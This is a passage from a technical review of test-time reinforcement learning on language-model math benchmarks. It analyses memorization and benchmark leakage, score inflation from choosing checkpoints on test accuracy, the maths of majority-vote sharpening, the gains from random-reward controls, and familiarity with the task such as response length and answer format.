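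One explanation for the effect of random rewards is the clipping in GRPO. On average, clipping pushes a token's probability back up after a large fall and back down after a large rise. If a token already has a probability of 0.85, a 20% rise would take it past 1, so clipping never pushes it back down. Training therefore reinforces the outputs the model was already confident in, which on a contaminated benchmark include memorized solutions.

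Some of the difference in results between the two sets of problems may come from the type of problem rather than from memory. The arithmetic problems have long decimal answers and needed a graded reward in place of the usual 0 or 1, and the model was less certain of its tokens on them. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that learning the expected format explains part of the rise on MATH-500.

Majority voting would be effective at bringing out an answer the model had partly memorized, because recall tends to produce the same answer each time, while failed attempts often end in different numbers. Zuo and colleagues report that at the start of training on AIME 2024, the most common answer made up only 16.6% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's responses, so an answer that appeared in 11 of 64 responses could win the vote. If the model had learned that answer in pretraining, training on it would raise the score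 on that problem from about 17% towards 100%, even though adaptation used no labels. An outside observer would see the same result if the model had worked the answer out.

Some more recent models can recite most of a test set. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave four base models (models that have only been pretrained) a few solved examples and one test question from each of 20 benchmarks, and let them keep writing after they had answered. The researchers counted another test question as leaked only if the model wrote out its full text, any answer options and the reference answer, none of which was in the prompt. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 80.1% of GSM8K and 96.3% of the programming problems in HumanEval, including a misspelling in one of the originals. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 0.8% of GSM8K and 9.1% of HumanEval.

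Qin and colleagues also propose an Anti-Hack score, which counts every leaked question as wrong but keeps it in the total. ERNIE's average over the 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first to last among the four models. DeepSeek's fell from 78.0 to 76.5. About a third of DeepSeek's drop comes from WinoGrande, where matches are not evidence of leakage because the sentences come in pairs and a model can write one after seeing the other.

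The Anti-Hack score is deliberately harsh, because a model might have solved many of the leaked questions anyway. ERNIE's GSM8K score drops from 91.2 to 17.2, but the published figures imply that it correctly answered about 86% of the questions it had not recited and 92% of those it had. On GPQA-Main, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions, the same calculation gives 50% and 76%. Recall may matter more on hard questions, though the recited questions could also have been easier. *Keep Evaluation Fair* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a larger difference for the code model StarCoder-7B, whose pass@1 score was 4.9 times higher on 108 problems found in its training data than on the others.

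None of the four base models recited a complete MATH-500 problem with its answer. The four did not include a Qwen model, and Qin and colleagues caution that finding no matches does not show the training data were clean. Their test also demands more of a model than the one by Wu and colleagues, who supplied more than half of each problem. Anyone who adapted ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base to GSM8K without labels would start from weights that can already reproduce most of the answers.

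Memorization can't explain all of TTRL's gains. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, TTRL raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score from 12.2 to 20.0 on AIME 2024 and from 6.1 to 17.4 on AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the model. The evidence is limited, since each benchmark has 30 problems and similar versions of several AIME 2025 problems were online before the contest. A smaller, 3-billion-parameter Qwen model gained less than a point on AIME 2025.

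### Choices guided by test accuracy

Researchers who check test accuracy to decide when to stop training or which temperature to use let the true answers influence the result, even if the model never trains on them. This can happen with any method. The usual protection is to make such choices on a separate validation set, but TTRL has none when the same questions are used for both adaptation and scoring.

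Zuo and colleagues say they chose 80, 30 and 10 passes for AIME 2024, AMC and MATH-500 based on the size of each dataset, and that smaller and harder sets need more exploration. The training temperature was 1.0 for the Qwen2.5-Math models and for models already trained in long reasoning, and 0.6 for the rest. The failed runs on AIME 2024 had persistently high entropy, which a researcher could notice without labels. For choosing a checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved during training), an appendix lists three measures that need no labels: entropy, the average reward from voting, and the share of responses that give the most common answer. These "inform the selection of the optimal checkpoint", but the paper gives no rule for using them. It also doesn't describe a separate set of questions for choosing the temperature, batch size or number of passes. The paper doesn't rule out that test accuracy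 influenced these decisions, though it may not have.

A calculation shows how much could be at stake. Suppose a run saves 20 checkpoints, each with a true accuracy of 40%, and a researcher scores one answer per question on 30 questions. The standard deviation of each score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.4 \times 0.6}{30}} \approx 8.9 \text{ points}.$$

If the 20 scores were independent, the highest would on average be about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The researcher would report roughly 57% for a model whose accuracy is 40%, which is 17 points too high. If the researcher also chose among five temperatures, there would be 100 candidates, and the reported score would be about 22 points too high.

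Real checkpoints from one run share most of their training and tend to get the same questions right, so their scores are correlated. If every pair of scores has a correlation of $\rho$, the expected inflation is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$, because picking the best checkpoint gains nothing from luck that all of them share. At a correlation of 0.9, the 17 points become about 5. The independent case therefore gives an upper bound on the expected inflation for 20 checkpoints of equal accuracy.

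TTRL's main results average over 16 responses per question, which cuts the luck from sampling to a quarter, leaving an inflation of at most about 4 points. That is far too small to explain a rise from 12.9 to 40.2. But averaging helps less after TTRL than before it, because training makes the responses to a question agree. If all 16 responses give the same answer, averaging them is no better than sampling one, and checkpoints still differ in which questions they consistently answer correctly.

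Some later papers leave less room for such choices. Wang and colleagues give all methods the same fixed amount of training on each benchmark and report the final checkpoint, reasoning that a user would not know when a model had begun to get worse. Three of their 30 TTRL runs collapsed before the end, and they mark these as failures, though reporting the best checkpoint could have shown a gain. *Sharpen Before You Adapt* (2026) compares five starting models under one frozen protocol, with 15 updates, the same questions, matched random seeds and validation at four set points. A fixed protocol prevents tuning in favor of one model or method, but it fully removes selection on test accuracy only if the researchers settled it before they saw any scores on the same benchmark.

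### Training on the true answers as a comparison

One experiment by Zuo and colleagues bears directly on the defence that nothing leaked. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 with TTRL and, separately, with ordinary reinforcement learning that used the true answers. They call the second procedure "RL (leakage)" and treat it as an upper bound on TTRL's performance. The two accuracy curves nearly coincide.

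*TTRL: Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* presents the method as efficient because the model improved about as much without supervision as with it. The paper also suggests that TTRL may have advantages over the standard practice of training on one set of questions and testing on another. A sceptic could draw the opposite conclusion from the same results, because TTRL produces almost the same score as training on the test answers, and nobody would accept that score as a measure of a model's mathematical ability.

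When the pseudo-label is the true answer, each response gets the same reward under both procedures, so the procedures are identical on that question. This helps explain why the curves are so close. The experiment shows that withholding the answers lowered performance only slightly on this benchmark. Voting therefore worked well here as a substitute for labels, and the result also undermines the idea that a score must be free of leakage because training used no labels.

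But both curves measure accuracy on the training questions, so the experiment can't show how much of either gain is specific to MATH-500. Training on true answers can also teach skills that carry over to other questions, so TTRL's resemblance to it doesn't prove that TTRL's gain is spurious.

RL (leakage) is a reasonable upper bound for this kind of training, but not for how much leaked answers could raise a score. It reveals the answers only through rewards of 0 or 1, so the model learns nothing from a question when every sampled response is wrong. A model trained directly on the written answers could probably memorize all 500.

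MATH-500 is also the benchmark where Qwen2.5-Math-7B shows the most signs of memorization, which may partly explain why its votes worked so well as labels. A more informative experiment would repeat both runs on problems newer than the model, then score the resulting models on other new problems that neither run had used. If TTRL's transductive gap were clearly smaller than that of RL (leakage), withholding the answers would have given some protection.

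## How majority-vote training raises accuracy

TTRL can raise a model's scores by 30 points or more without giving it any new information about which answers are right. This is partly because a model trained on its own majority answers gives them more often, which raises its score wherever those answers are correct. He and colleagues, several of whom also wrote the TTRL paper, worked out the mathematics of this process, known as sharpening. In the cases with enough published figures to check, sharpening alone could account for roughly half of the gain. The rest probably comes from training on one question affecting the answers to others, since the model uses the same weights for all of them.

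### Sharpening on a single question

Consider one question in isolation. Let $\pi_k(y)$ be the probability of response $y$ before an update and $r(y)$ its reward. The aim is a new policy $\pi$ that earns a high average reward while staying close to $\pi_k$:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k).$$

The divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is zero if the two policies are identical and positive otherwise, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving away. Now define another policy,

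$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_k(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting it into the objective gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

Only the last term depends on $\pi$, and it vanishes when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best possible policy.

With a vote's rewards of 1 and 0, the probability of each majority response grows by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$ relative to the rest. If $p$ is the total probability of the majority answer before the step and $p'$ its probability afterwards, then

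$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Each idealized step multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. Suppose $\beta = 1$, the most likely answer is wrong and has probability 0.40, and the correct answer has probability 0.30.

| Steps | Wrong majority answer | Correct answer | All other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
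| 2 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Had the leading answer been correct, accuracy would have risen from 40% to 93%.

He and colleagues' Theorem 1 describes where this process ends. It has two assumptions:

1. Majority stability: the majority answer stays the same as in the first vote.
2. Effective learning: every update raises that answer's probability.

The probability of the first majority answer then converges geometrically to 1. With full idealized steps, each step eventually multiplies the total probability of all other answers by a factor of $e^{-1/\beta}$, which reduces it to about 37% of its previous value at $\beta = 1$. Responses that reach the majority answer keep their original proportions relative to each other, so a model that used two methods to get there would still use both in the same ratio.

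The second assumption is slightly too weak as stated, because a probability can rise forever and still level off at 0.7. The appendix proof uses a stronger version, in which each update covers at least some fixed fraction of the distance to $\pi^*$. The theorem also measures each step from the current model rather than the original one. If the penalty were tied to the original model, the probability would stop rising after the first row of the table, at 0.64. This makes little difference in practice, because researchers use a tiny $\beta$ or none. He et al. use no penalty by default, and when they added one they set $\beta$ to 0.005, which would allow the odds to grow by a factor of $e^{200}$.

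To check the theorem, they trained on four MATH-500 questions separately, with 1,024 responses per vote. Each question's majority answer stayed the same throughout, and its share of the responses rose from between 7% and 15% to at least 98.5% after 50 steps. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) had already stated a similar result, that majority-vote rewards drive the probability of a model's most likely response to 1. *Co-RL* (2026) extends the analysis to votes with few responses on questions with two possible answers. The less likely answer sometimes wins such a vote by chance, but on average training still makes the more likely answer even more likely.

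### The majority-vote ceiling

Sharpening can raise a benchmark score without correcting any wrong majority answers. For example, suppose a model is tested on two questions. On the first, the correct answer is the most common, with 40% of responses. On the second, the correct answer gets 30%, and a wrong answer is more common. Average pass@1 is 35%. After complete sharpening, the model always gets the first question right and the second wrong, so average pass@1 rises to 50%. A majority vote over many responses would have scored 50% before training. Sharpening alone can only bring pass@1 to the initial maj@n.

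For questions with two possible answers, Wang and colleagues give a formula for their split of voting errors into the model's own bias and bad luck in sampling. Let $q$ be the probability that a single response is correct. Set $b = 1$ if the model's more probable answer is wrong, which they call population-majority bias, and $b = 0$ otherwise. Let $V$ be the probability that a vote among $n$ responses disagrees with the more probable answer. The probability of a wrong pseudo-label is then

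$$U = b + (1-2b)\,V, \qquad \text{with } V \le e^{-2n(q-1/2)^2}.$$

$U$ equals $V$ when the model favors the right answer and $1 - V$ when it favors the wrong one. If $q$ is 0.6, a vote among 15 responses picks the wrong answer about 21% of the time, and a vote among 63 does so about 5% of the time. If $q$ is 0.4, these error rates are 79% and 95%.

Wang and colleagues compared votes of 16, 32 and 64 responses on AMC. Larger votes gave steadier pseudo-labels and a steadier rise in accuracy, as the formula predicts for the part of the error due to chance. In results from He and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 28.1 with a vote of two, 38.4 with 32, and 37.3 with 1,024, which suggests that the rest of the error soon dominates. The slight fall at the end could be because a few correct answers had been winning small votes by chance.

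Wu, Tan and colleagues observe in *Beyond Majority Voting* that correct solutions to complex problems are often in the minority. Their method takes one solution for each distinct answer, summarizes it, and prompts the model to choose the most plausible. On AIME 2024, training on these choices raised Qwen3-8B's score from 29.1 to 55.8, 9.1 points higher than with standard TTRL. Vote counts can't reveal this bias toward wrong answers, but the gain from comparing solutions suggests that a model can sometimes recognize a better answer than the one it gives most often. The initial maj@n therefore limits how far sharpening by votes can raise accuracy, but it doesn't limit everything the model could get right.

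### Scores above the ceiling

TTRL has raised a model's average accuracy above this ceiling, its initial majority-vote accuracy. Zuo and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average score on AMC ended more than 20 points above its initial maj@16. Later figures from He and colleagues imply a margin of about 11 points, from an initial maj@16 of 38.1 to a final average of 48.9. (Their text gives the benchmark as AIME 2024, but the scores match TTRL's results on AMC.) In those figures, the gain over the model's initial average of 28.6 is about 20 points, close to the margin Zuo and colleagues report over maj@16. Different runs or sampling settings might explain the discrepancy, but the final average is above the initial maj@16 in both reports.

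Taking the vote over more responses doesn't close the gap. The table compares scores before and after TTRL, with votes over 1,024 responses on AMC and 64 on MATH-500. The initial vote on MATH-500 is from TTRL's results, as quoted in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026).

| Model and benchmark | Average before | Majority vote before | Average after | Share of gain below the ceiling |
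|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, AMC | 28.6 | 37.3 | 48.9 | 43% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AMC | 35.6 | 50.8 | 68.1 | 47% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 46.7 | 66.4 | 83.4 | 54% |

The last column shows how much of the gain sharpening could have produced if the model had learned to always give its initial majority answer. Sharpening may have contributed less, since TTRL might not have made the model reliably correct on every question whose initial majority answer was right.

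Theorem 1 is correct, but it assumes majority stability, which fails here. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's maj@64 rose from 66.4 to 85.2, so the majority answer was right on 94 more of the 500 questions. Wang and colleagues also found that adapted models solved some questions that the initial vote got wrong.

Zuo and colleagues attribute the improvement to repeated voting, because a better model produces better pseudo-labels, which improve the model further. But new votes on an isolated question would mostly confirm the previous majority answer, as they did in He and colleagues' four runs. Chance could overturn a narrow lead, but it would overturn correct leads as well as wrong ones, so a large net improvement needs something that favors correct answers. The model may learn to present its answers in a form the program can extract, since only those answers are counted. Training on some questions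 may also improve its reasoning on others.

### Correct rewards from a wrong label

A wrong pseudo-label also does less damage than one might expect, because it still gives the correct reward of 0 to any wrong response that differs from it. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit".

Suppose that a wrong answer wins the vote with a share $w$ of the responses, while the correct answer has a share $c$. The winning responses earn 1 when they should earn 0, and the correct responses earn 0 when they should earn 1. All the other responses receive the right reward, so

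$$\text{reward accuracy} = 1 - w - c.$$

In the earlier example, where four of eight responses ended in 12 and two in the true answer 15, reward accuracy is $1 - 0.5 - 0.25 = 25\%$. (He and colleagues describe a correct minority response that earns 0 as a lucky hit, but that reward is an error.)

On AIME 2024, the initial votes of Qwen2.5-Math-7B had a label accuracy of 37% and a reward accuracy of 92%. The formula reconciles the two figures. On the 37% of questions with a correct pseudo-label, every reward is right. For the overall figure to reach 92%, the average reward accuracy on the other 63% must satisfy

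$$0.37 + 0.63\,(1 - w - c) = 0.92,$$

which gives $w + c \approx 0.13$. On a typical wrongly labeled question, the winning answer and the correct answer together made up only about 13% of the responses. The remaining 87% were other wrong answers, and they correctly earned 0.

The model's pass@1 was 12.9%, and its most common answer made up 16.6% of responses on average. These figures suggest that the correct answer received about 29% of responses on questions where it won the vote. On questions where it lost, it received about 3%, and the winning wrong answer received about 9%. These estimates are rough because the pass@1 score used a lower sampling temperature than training did.

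A reward accuracy of 92% should be compared with the accuracy of giving every response 0, which would have been about 87% because the model was wrong about 87% of the time. Giving every response 0 would have taught the model nothing, since all the advantages would have been zero. On the wrongly labeled questions alone, it would have been about 97% accurate, compared with 87% for the vote. Zuo and colleagues note that weaker models can have more accurate rewards. This is largely because nearly all of their responses should get a 0.

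Reward accuracy also counts every response equally, whereas GRPO does not. If a wrong answer wins the vote with 9% of the responses, each of those responses gets an advantage of about +3.2, and each of the others, including the correct ones, gets about −0.3. Because the advantages in a group add up to zero, this 9% accounts for half of the total weight in the update, all of it in favor of the wrong answer. Lucky hits therefore can't correct the question on which they occur, but they may help on other questions if discouraging scattered mistakes weakens tendencies that also cause errors there.

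Lucky hits become rarer as the model's wrong answers converge on a single answer. In the sharpening example above, reward accuracy falls from 30% to 18%, 8% and then 3% over three steps. With only two possible answers, a wrong pseudo-label reverses every reward. With four options, as on GPQA Diamond, at most two-thirds of the rewards can be right when the label is wrong, and only if all responses are split equally among the three wrong options. This may be another reason Qwen2.5-Math-7B did not improve on that benchmark.

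*TR-ICRL* (2026), a method that feeds rewards back to the model as text, had a label accuracy of 16.56% and a reward accuracy of 71.71% on AIME 2024, and 20.00% and 73.33% on AIME 2025. By the same formula, $w + c$ on wrongly labeled questions was about one-third, so the errors were less scattered than in TTRL's example. *TRUER* (2026) cautions that rewarding a wrong consensus may reinforce a model's existing errors. It proposes a separate reward corrector, trained on other questions with known answers, that focuses on wrong majority answers and correct minority answers.

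### How training on one question changes another

To see what happens without help from other questions, He and colleagues first trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 randomly chosen MATH-500 questions, one question per run, for 100 passes each. The reward was the average log-probability of a response's tokens rather than a majority vote, so the runs are indirect evidence about TTRL. However, He and colleagues sketch an argument that rewards of this kind also sharpen a model's preferences.

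In 22 of the 25 runs, the model's greedy answer stayed right or stayed wrong while the model grew more confident. Two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. In the two runs that improved, training still reinforced the highest-reward responses, which happened to be correct most of the time even though the greedy answer began wrong.

The researchers then trained the model separately on each of six questions on which the highest-reward response was mostly wrong, using the same settings, and tested it on two questions it had not trained on. Its answers to both changed from wrong to right. So training that reinforces errors on one question can correct the model's answer to another.

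This small demonstration used two favorable test questions. The model's answers to both had changed from wrong to right when it trained on them directly, so it may already have been close to answering them correctly. A comparison run with random rewards would show whether almost any training would have had the same effect.

Another of their experiments used majority voting itself. They selected 32 questions on which the base model's majority answer was wrong and appeared in more than 40% of 64 responses. Early in training, the majority answer was correct on one or two of these questions. After 100 steps, it was correct on none, and the responses had increasingly converged on wrong answers. Yet the model's scores on AIME 2024 and AMC rose. Training can therefore transfer to other problems and raise accuracy there while accuracy on the adaptation set falls.

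Wilson and colleagues give the most detailed explanation of how this kind of transfer could work. Each question contributes a gradient, the direction in which its rewards push the weights, and an update adds these gradients. In their main experiment, Qwen3-4B-Base trained on 256 different problems per step, with 16 responses to each. At batch sizes of 64 to 128, a question's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question, and the other questions in the batch accounted for nearly all of it.

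The majority answer was wrong on 76 questions in the first batch, but the combined update still pushed the model towards the correct answer on 82% of them. Among questions outside the training set, wrong majorities later became correct about three times as often as resampling alone would produce. These changes violate majority stability and raise accuracy.

On this account, correct answers win out because gradients from true labels tend to share a direction, perhaps since sound reasoning has something in common across problems. For Qwen3-4B-Base, on questions with a correct majority, the average cosine between two such gradients was 0.022 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions). The errors that wrong votes introduced were about as unrelated to each other as gradients from random rewards. Unrelated errors grow only with the square root of the number of questions, while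 a shared signal eventually grows in proportion to that number.

Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of questions with wrong labels, $N$ the number of questions in the batch, and $\rho$ the average cosine between true-label gradients. If the errors are unrelated to one another and individually as large as the true gradients, the sideways part of the update, relative to the update from true labels, has size

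$$\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{1 + (N-1)\rho}} .$$

With 30% wrong labels and $\rho = 0.022$, the result is about 0.21 for a batch of 256 questions and 0.43 for a batch of 30. Larger batches cancel more of the error only if the errors are unrelated. Wilson and colleagues found that reversing up to 30% of the true rewards at random preserved the direction of the update, but reversing the same share by a single rule based on response length ruined it.

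Across five models from the Qwen and Llama families, majority-vote and true-label updates had the same expected direction, within measurement error. Despite this similarity between individual updates, the model trained on true labels had higher majority-vote accuracy on new questions at the end of the run.

Sharpening also continues alongside the transfer. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) tracked a model's performance on 512 held-out questions during majority-vote training. After 40 steps, pass@1 was 20.0 points above the starting model's and pass@32 was 4.3 points above it. After 100 steps, pass@1 was still 16.9 points higher, but pass@32 had fallen to 4.9 points below the start. The model was right more often on a single attempt but could no longer find some answers that it used to reach occasionally. On 82 questions that the starting model had never solved in 32 attempts, the rate of its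 most common wrong answer rose from 0.22 to 0.36 with training.

Wilson and colleagues' account doesn't fit AIME 2024, the benchmark behind TTRL's headline result, as well. They estimate that the shared signal starts to dominate in batches of roughly 40 to 50 questions, and AIME 2024 has only 30. TTRL also goes through those questions 80 times, so a persistent wrong majority pushes the weights in a similar direction on every pass, and Wilson and colleagues warn that errors can accumulate when training repeats the same questions. Their account also doesn't fully explain the run on 32 wrongly labeled questions, which had almost no correct labels to outweigh the errors. Lucky hits can't fully explain that run either, because the wrong answers began with more than 40% of the votes, so fewer than 60% of the rewards could have been right.

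## Familiarity with the task as a source of the gains

Some of what carries over from one question to another may be familiarity with the task, meaning knowledge of the expected answer format, the prompt style and the length limit. This is different from ability, which a model needs to solve a problem however it is posed. Suppose a model correctly works out that an answer is 15, then invents further problems and keeps writing until it reaches the limit. The scoring program may extract the wrong number, or none. Teaching the model to stop after its answer would raise its score on that question from zero to one without improving its mathematics.

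Familiarity with the task is hard to separate from skill, since finishing a long calculation in few tokens takes some skill. An evaluator can test for familiarity by giving the unadapted model a longer limit, a clearer prompt or an answer extractor that accepts more formats. If these changes reproduce part of TTRL's gain, that part probably came from familiarity.

### Shorter responses on MATH-500

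Zuo and colleagues adapted Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B to each difficulty level of MATH-500 separately and recorded the average length of its responses, which they capped at 3,072 tokens.

| Level | Accuracy before → after (%) | Points gained | Tokens before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 25.9 → 71.2 | 45.4 | 2,339 → 624 |
| 2 | 33.0 → 76.2 | 43.2 | 2,125 → 614 |
| 3 | 36.3 → 76.3 | 40.0 | 2,121 → 672 |
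| 4 | 32.5 → 58.7 | 26.2 | 1,775 → 784 |
| 5 (hardest) | 22.3 → 39.2 | 16.8 | 1,751 → 985 |

Before adaptation, the model wrote the most on the easiest problems, and it scored lower on level 1 than on level 4. A habit of continuing to write after the solution could explain this pattern, but the difficulty of the mathematics can't. At every level, adaptation raised the score by 2.2 to 2.9 points for each 100 tokens it cut from the responses.

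An average of 2,339 tokens under a limit of 3,072 suggests that many responses ran into the limit. Let $f$ be the share that did. If the responses that finished averaged 624 tokens, as they did after training, then

$$3072f + 624(1-f) = 2339, \qquad f \approx 0.70 .$$

If every response that hit the limit scored zero, the 25.9% accuracy came entirely from the 30% of responses that finished, which were right about 86% of the time. This exceeds the 71.2% the model reached after training, so on these assumptions, learning to finish within the limit could account for the entire gain on level 1. The same calculation predicts 57% on level 4 and 35% on level 5, close to the 58.7% and 39.2% that Zuo and colleagues measured.

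These assumptions are generous, however. If the finished responses had averaged 1,500 tokens, about 53% would have hit the limit, and truncation could explain roughly 30 of the 45 points on level 1. If every response had been close to 2,339 tokens, truncation would explain none of them. Some responses may also have given a correct boxed answer before reaching the limit, and the responses that finished may have been to the easier questions. Based on average lengths alone, truncation could therefore explain anything from none of the gain to all of it. Zuo and colleagues' explanation, that the model knew too little to learn from the hard problems, could also be partly right.

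Counting how many responses reach the length limit before and after training would narrow the range. A better test would rescore the unadapted model with a longer limit and, separately, with a rule that ends each response at its first complete boxed answer. If its level 1 score rose to about 70%, TTRL had mostly taught the model to end its responses sooner.

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu made such a comparison in a 2025 analysis of seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for language models, checking each paper's score for the starting model against the figure from the model's developer or a standardized evaluation. Most of the papers had understated the starting score considerably, and in quite a few cases the trained model did worse than the properly evaluated starting model. Likely causes of the low starting scores included poor prompts, faulty answer extraction, unsuitable temperatures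 and short token limits. Some of the official Qwen figures come from prompts that include solved examples, so they aren't entirely comparable with the papers' scores. Chandak and colleagues argue that a method said to improve reasoning should still beat a baseline that requires no training.

### Random rewards as a control

A better prompt shows what a model can do without training. Researchers can also train the model with random rewards to see what training does when the reward carries no information about the answers. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 300 steps on problems from outside the benchmarks and varied the rule for giving a reward of 1. Before training, the model scored 49.4 on MATH-500.

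| Responses that earn a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| Those with the true answer | 29.1 |
| Those matching the starting model's majority answer | 27.1 |
| Those matching a majority answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| A random half | 21.4 |
| Any with a non-empty answer box | 13.8 |

Majority voting produced a gain of 27 points, less than six points more than random rewards did. A researcher who had tried only majority voting might have credited it with the whole gain. Rewarding the model for filling in the answer box, regardless of the answer, produced half as large a gain as majority voting.

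These figures can't simply be subtracted from TTRL's, because Shao and colleagues fixed the majority answers before training and never trained on the test questions in this experiment. On AIME 2024, random rewards raised the same model's score by 10.2 points and true answers by 15.3, while TTRL, which trained on AIME 2024 itself, gained 27.3. The evaluation settings differ, but random rewards on other problems evidently don't explain all of TTRL's gain. On AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the models, the rewards other than the true answer changed the score by −0.4 to 4.5 points.

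Part of the gain from random rewards came from a change of style. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often reasons by writing Python code that it cannot run. Before training, 65% of its responses to MATH-500 contained code. Of these, 60.9% were correct, compared with 28.0% of the rest. After training with spurious rewards, the share of responses with code rose above 90%. If the two accuracy rates had stayed the same, a rise from 65% to 90% would have added about 8 points, and a rise to 100% about 11.5. Other causes would then account for roughly half or more of the 21.4-point gain.

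The effect depends heavily on the model. Random and wrong-answer rewards did little for Llama and OLMo models or made them worse. Shao and colleagues also ran TTRL on ten models for 100 steps. It consistently improved the Qwen models but, with few exceptions, not the others. Zuo and colleagues had reported gains of 15 and 18 points on MATH-500 for two of the same Llama models, so the two groups disagree about how well TTRL works outside the Qwen family.

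Researchers disagree about why random rewards work. Wu and colleagues pointed to clipping and memorized answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also favors memorization and traces it to particular layers. However, it treats every question that went from wrong to right as leaked, which assumes part of its conclusion. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports gains from random rewards outside the Qwen family and finds the clipping effect too small to explain them. Its explanation is that a stronger model produces fewer wrong responses for a random reward to reinforce. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review from October, concludes that the question is still open because the experiments differ in their prompts, clipping and models.

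In the experiment most relevant to familiarity, *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) took a partly trained version of OLMo-2-7B and trained it further with random rewards, replacing the question in each prompt with random tokens. Before this training, the model solved 20.5% of a set of synthetic arithmetic problems. When the prompts kept the instruction to solve a math problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a marked line, the best of 32 runs reached 68.5%. Without the instruction, every recorded score was between 14.5% and 23%. The training included no real problems and no information about correctness, so the successful runs probably improved how the model used skills it already had.

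Most runs gain far less than the best one. In a related experiment with an earlier version of the model, the best of 16 runs rose from 13.5% to 80.0%, but the average gain was 4.5 points. Mao and colleagues also found that random rewards worked well only once the model had begun mid-training, a late stage of training on curated data, some of it focused on particular tasks. At the end of ordinary pretraining, rewards for correct answers already worked, but random rewards did little.

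A fair control for TTRL would use the same questions, number of updates and share of rewarded responses, but assign the rewards at random and average the results over several runs. Only the difference between TTRL's gain and the control's gain could count as evidence that voting taught the model something. In the February 2026 revision of their abstract, Shao and colleagues warn that random rewards can produce large gains on Qwen models without improving their capabilities.

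### Giving every model the same preparation

Models arrive at a benchmark with different amounts of familiarity, which distorts comparisons even if nobody trains on the test questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, studied this with 56 base models. They call the problem "training on the test task" and regard it as legitimate, or at least unavoidable, unlike training on test data. A developer might, for example, include many question-and-answer exercises in the pretraining data. They modelled accuracy $A$ as

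$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r,$$

where $C$ is the computation used in pretraining, $c_e$ the point at which accuracy starts to rise above the chance level $r$, and $N$ is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones. The coefficient $\theta$ is the advantage of newer models at equal computation. It was about 7 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and 19 points on GSM8K.

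The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. After that, $\theta$ was small and no longer statistically significant. When they instead fine-tuned only some of the older models, a gap like the original one appeared, and it closed after further training of all the models.

Another of their experiments changed only the format of the questions. Evaluators usually score two other benchmarks, ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, by checking which of four answers the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Newer models had no significant advantage when scored this way, but they had a large one when the researchers listed the same answers as options to choose from, as MMLU does. The gap on MMLU disappeared when the researchers scored it by the probability of each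 answer. Memorized test questions are an unlikely explanation, because the gap depended on the format. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare their remedy to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners accustomed to high altitude had an edge. The organizers did not ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) applied the remedy to 61 models and 24 benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. They measured agreement between two benchmarks with Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that both rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The average tau rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, this means two benchmarks agreed on about 88% of model pairs on average, up from 76%.

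Agreement alone doesn't prove that the new rankings are right, since a procedure that erased everything except differences in model size would also make benchmarks agree. But Zhang and colleagues have some independent support. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how well each base model predicted text written in 2025, after all the models had been released. The resulting ranking agreed well with the rankings after fine-tuning (average tau 0.78). For instruction-tuned models, the average was only 0.51. Zhang and colleagues describe the result of train-before-test as a model's "potential" and recommend reporting it alongside the ordinary score, which remains the better guide for someone who will use the model without further training.

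### One labeled example, then a vote

Train-before-test needs training data, and AIME, for instance, has no official training set. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, therefore use the benchmark itself. For each model, their method has three steps:

1. Train with GRPO on a single labeled question, rewarding the true answer, so that the model learns the format.
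2. Run TTRL on the benchmark's other questions for 300 steps. Each step uses four questions, with 32 responses to each for both the vote and the update.
3. Score the adapted model on those questions, averaging over 32 responses.

On MATH-500, the second step amounts to about 2.4 passes through the questions, while Zuo and colleagues used ten. For AIME, the labeled question came from 2023, and the vote covered the 2024 and 2025 problems together.

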